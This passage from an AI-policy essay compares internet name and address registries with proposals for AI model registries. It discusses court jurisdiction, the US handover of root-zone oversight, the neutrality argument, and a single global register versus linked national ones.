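A court can fine a company, seize its property or jail its managers only where it can reach them. A registry can therefore ignore most foreign demands but has to obey the courts at home, as AFRINIC found in Mauritius. Verisign in the United States and RIPE NCC in the Netherlands both obey binding local orders, but American prosecutors have a routine legal way to seize a domain name, while the Dutch police had only a vague article about their general duties to rely on.

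As with internet registries, the location of a global AI registry would affect which country's courts could order changes to its entries. If it were in Virginia, an American prosecutor could ask a judge to have an entry altered, and a hospital in Spain that consulted the registry would see the altered version. If it were in Geneva or Singapore, Swiss or Singaporean judges would have that power instead. A treaty could give the registry immunity, as many international organisations have, but governments would first have to agree on the treaty.

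### How the United States gave up the root

For ICANN's first 18 years, the US government had a power over the root that no other government had. ICANN performed IANA's functions under a contract with the Department of Commerce, whose officials approved each change to the root zone. In 1998 the US government planned to give up this role by September 2000, but it kept it until October 2016.

Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who leads the Internet Governance Project, tells the story in his book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*. In the interview *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), he blames much of the delay in ending American oversight on ICANN itself. When internet users elected some of ICANN's critics to its board, the other directors shut them out of decisions, and ICANN later abolished the elections. The American government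 didn't trust ICANN enough to give up its oversight, and other governments resented one state's control over a supposedly private system.

Mueller credits the change to a series of events:

- **December 2012:** At a United Nations telecommunications conference, American diplomats argued against government control of the internet. Other delegations pointed out that the United States had exactly such control over ICANN.
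- **June 2013:** Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. It had nothing to do with ICANN, but it made American oversight of anything on the internet harder to defend.
- **Early 2014:** The Commerce Department announced that it would let ICANN go, on condition that ICANN first became more accountable.
- **2016:** Senator Ted Cruz and others tried to stop the handover, saying that it would give the internet to Russia and China. They were a minority in the Senate, and they failed.

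An ICANN affiliate now does IANA's work. The US government no longer approves changes to the root zone, and no other government has taken over that role. Under ICANN's new bylaws, five groups representing address registries, generic domain names, country-code domain names, users and governments can together remove directors or reject a budget. Mueller campaigned for the handover, so he may judge its results too favorably, but the sequence of events is well documented.

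The handover made ICANN's answer to Ukraine more credible. If the Commerce Department had still been approving changes in February 2022, Fedorov could have taken his request to the White House, and a refusal would have looked like an American decision. However, ICANN is still a California corporation, subject to American courts and sanctions.

The conditions Mueller describes are mostly missing for AI. The United States has no global AI register to give away and has never promised one. Giving up the root was also a small loss for the US government, which had hardly used its power over it, whereas American officials see leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Donald Trump, who is now president, opposed the 2016 handover as a candidate.

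### The neutrality argument

These cases suggest an argument against using internet registries as a model for AI safety:

1. Registries of names and addresses keep the world's trust by refusing to judge what registrants do.
2. An AI safety registry exists to judge what developers do.
3. An AI safety registry therefore can't borrow that trust.

The claim about trust is well supported. RIPE NCC cited trust as a reason for refusing Ukraine's request. CircleID's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022) favoured strong sanctions against Russia's war effort but still called the request "misguided and dangerous" because it threatened neutral administration. If ICANN had removed .ru, officials in Beijing, Delhi and Brasília would have had to ask whether their own countries' domains could be removed too.

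Registries already judge some conduct. Registrars must act against phishing, and trademark panels decide whether somebody acted in bad faith. American seizures of domain names haven't driven people away from .com, which is still the most popular ending more than 14 years after bodog.com was seized. Many holders may feel that they need a .com name, so its popularity is better evidence of dependence than of trust. Still, people evidently tolerate a registry that removes names for fraud or on a judge's order, though no registry has risked taking sides between states.

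People within ICANN also disagree about where to draw the line. At its October 2025 meeting in Dublin, some participants said ICANN's narrow definition of abuse let online scams flourish, according to the Stimson Center. Others feared that a wider definition would lead to censorship and make ICANN more political.

Whether an AI registry judges conduct depends on its powers, so the argument is much stronger against a registry that issues licences than against one that only keeps a list. An official in New York who receives Northfield's disclosure statement only has to check that it is complete, but an official under the MONITOR bill would have to decide whether Heron was safe enough to release.

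The neutrality argument is mainly a problem for a single global registry with power over everyone's models. A national register can rely on the state's authority, as a tax office does, so Northfield has to file whether or not it considers the officials neutral. Foreign governments need to trust that register only if they want to use its entries.

### Recording while others judge

Supporters of a global registry could reply that it should only record facts and leave judgments to states. The 2022 statement proposed much the same for the internet. RIPE NCC's records would be left alone, and a separate body would publish a list of the addresses and names of, say, the Russian military and its propaganda outlets. Each network could then choose whether to block them. Network operators already use similar lists to block spam.

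For AI, the shared register might show when Northfield released Heron 1.2, and that the European Commission had restricted it but Korea had not. Heron would stay in the register. A hospital in Spain would follow the Commission's decision, while one in Seoul could ignore it.

This design works well for uncontroversial facts, but it has three weaknesses. The first is that someone has to decide what counts as a fact. "Northfield released version 1.2 in May" is easy to check, but whether "version 1.2 can help an amateur make a virus" is true depends on which test an evaluator used and how hard they tried. A registry that recorded such findings would in effect be judging conduct.

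A registry that only keeps records can also be forced to enforce other people's decisions. Verisign changed the entry for bodog.com under a court order in a Maryland gambling case, although it had taken no position on gambling itself. Having neutral staff gives a registry little protection if a judge in its own country can give them orders.

The effect of an entry also depends on the law. If customers may use only listed models, removing a model from the list is a severe penalty, no matter who makes the decision. The 2022 proposal avoided this because networks could ignore the blocklist. A purely factual AI register would also have to avoid it, by letting each country decide what a missing entry or an adverse note means for its own customers.

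### Where governments stood in late 2026

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. But Congress is considering national regulators, so the American objection is more to foreign control than to registers.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek agreement on a set of principles, the "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham hasn't proposed a register, but governments that want to tell each other about incidents will need a common way to name the models involved.

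China wants international rules and is also tightening its own. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. In October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China would therefore have records of some models that leave the country, though it has no obvious reason to share them.

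The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and plans another in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and can't bind anyone. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) think this is partly a virtue. They argue that the UN's long-running internet summit process succeeded by not attempting a treaty or central rules, though they admit it has been criticised for producing few results.

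In his 2024 keynote for the Internet Governance Project, Mueller was scathing about the idea of a global AI body. He asked what "point of leverage" it would have, noting that AI has no root zone to give everyone a shared interest in joining. His argument rules out, at least for now, a body that everyone joins out of self-interest, but it leaves room for smaller agreements between governments that already want to exchange information.

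### One global register or several linked ones

A single global register would have one authoritative entry for each model. With linked national registers, each country would keep its own entries and enforce its own law, but all would use the same identifiers and tell each other about changes. They would respond very differently to pressure:

| Event | One global register | Linked national registers |
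|---|---|---|
| The United States stays out | Many of the leading models are missing | Other countries list the American models sold to their own customers |
| China stays out | Chinese models are missing unless their developers volunteer | Other countries list the Chinese models on their markets, but not those used only in China |
| A major power demands a deletion | The registry deletes the entry for everyone, or refuses and risks losing a member | That country deletes its own entry, and the rest decide for themselves |
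| A court where the registry is based orders a change | The only entry changes | One entry changes, and people can see that the others disagree |

The DNSChanger case tested the linked arrangement on a small scale. An American order to lock address records went to all five regional registries. The registry in Virginia obeyed, but the one in Amsterdam waited for the Dutch police before acting, then lifted the lock early. The FBI couldn't control Europe's records by itself, and the investigation seems not to have suffered much. If one registry had held all the world's addresses, the result would have depended on which country its office was in.

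Linked registers have drawbacks too. Northfield might have to file in a dozen countries, and one might list Heron 1.2 as a new model while another treats it as an update. The regional internet registries avoid such conflicts because each address belongs to only one of them. A model sold everywhere belongs to no single country, so governments would need a rule for which country assigns its identifier. For example, the country where the developer has its headquarters could assign it, and the others could reuse it. If that country refused to take part, the first country to register the model could assign one.

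A major power could also pressure other countries directly. If Washington removed Heron and wanted Korea to do the same, it could threaten to withhold AI chips. Linking wouldn't prevent this, but Korean officials would have to make the decision themselves and explain it to Korean customers. Governments may more often demand the opposite, that a model from one of their own companies stay on sale. They could pressure any country that planned to remove it, and a small country with no evaluators would find it hard to defend its decision.

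Small countries may end up copying the American or European register, which would bring back some of the concentration that linking national registers was supposed to avoid, although they would be able to stop. Certifying national regulators, as Trager and colleagues proposed, could help small countries decide whom to copy, but the major powers would have to accept whoever did the certifying. Sharing identifiers and removal notices requires far less agreement, and two countries could start without waiting for anyone else.
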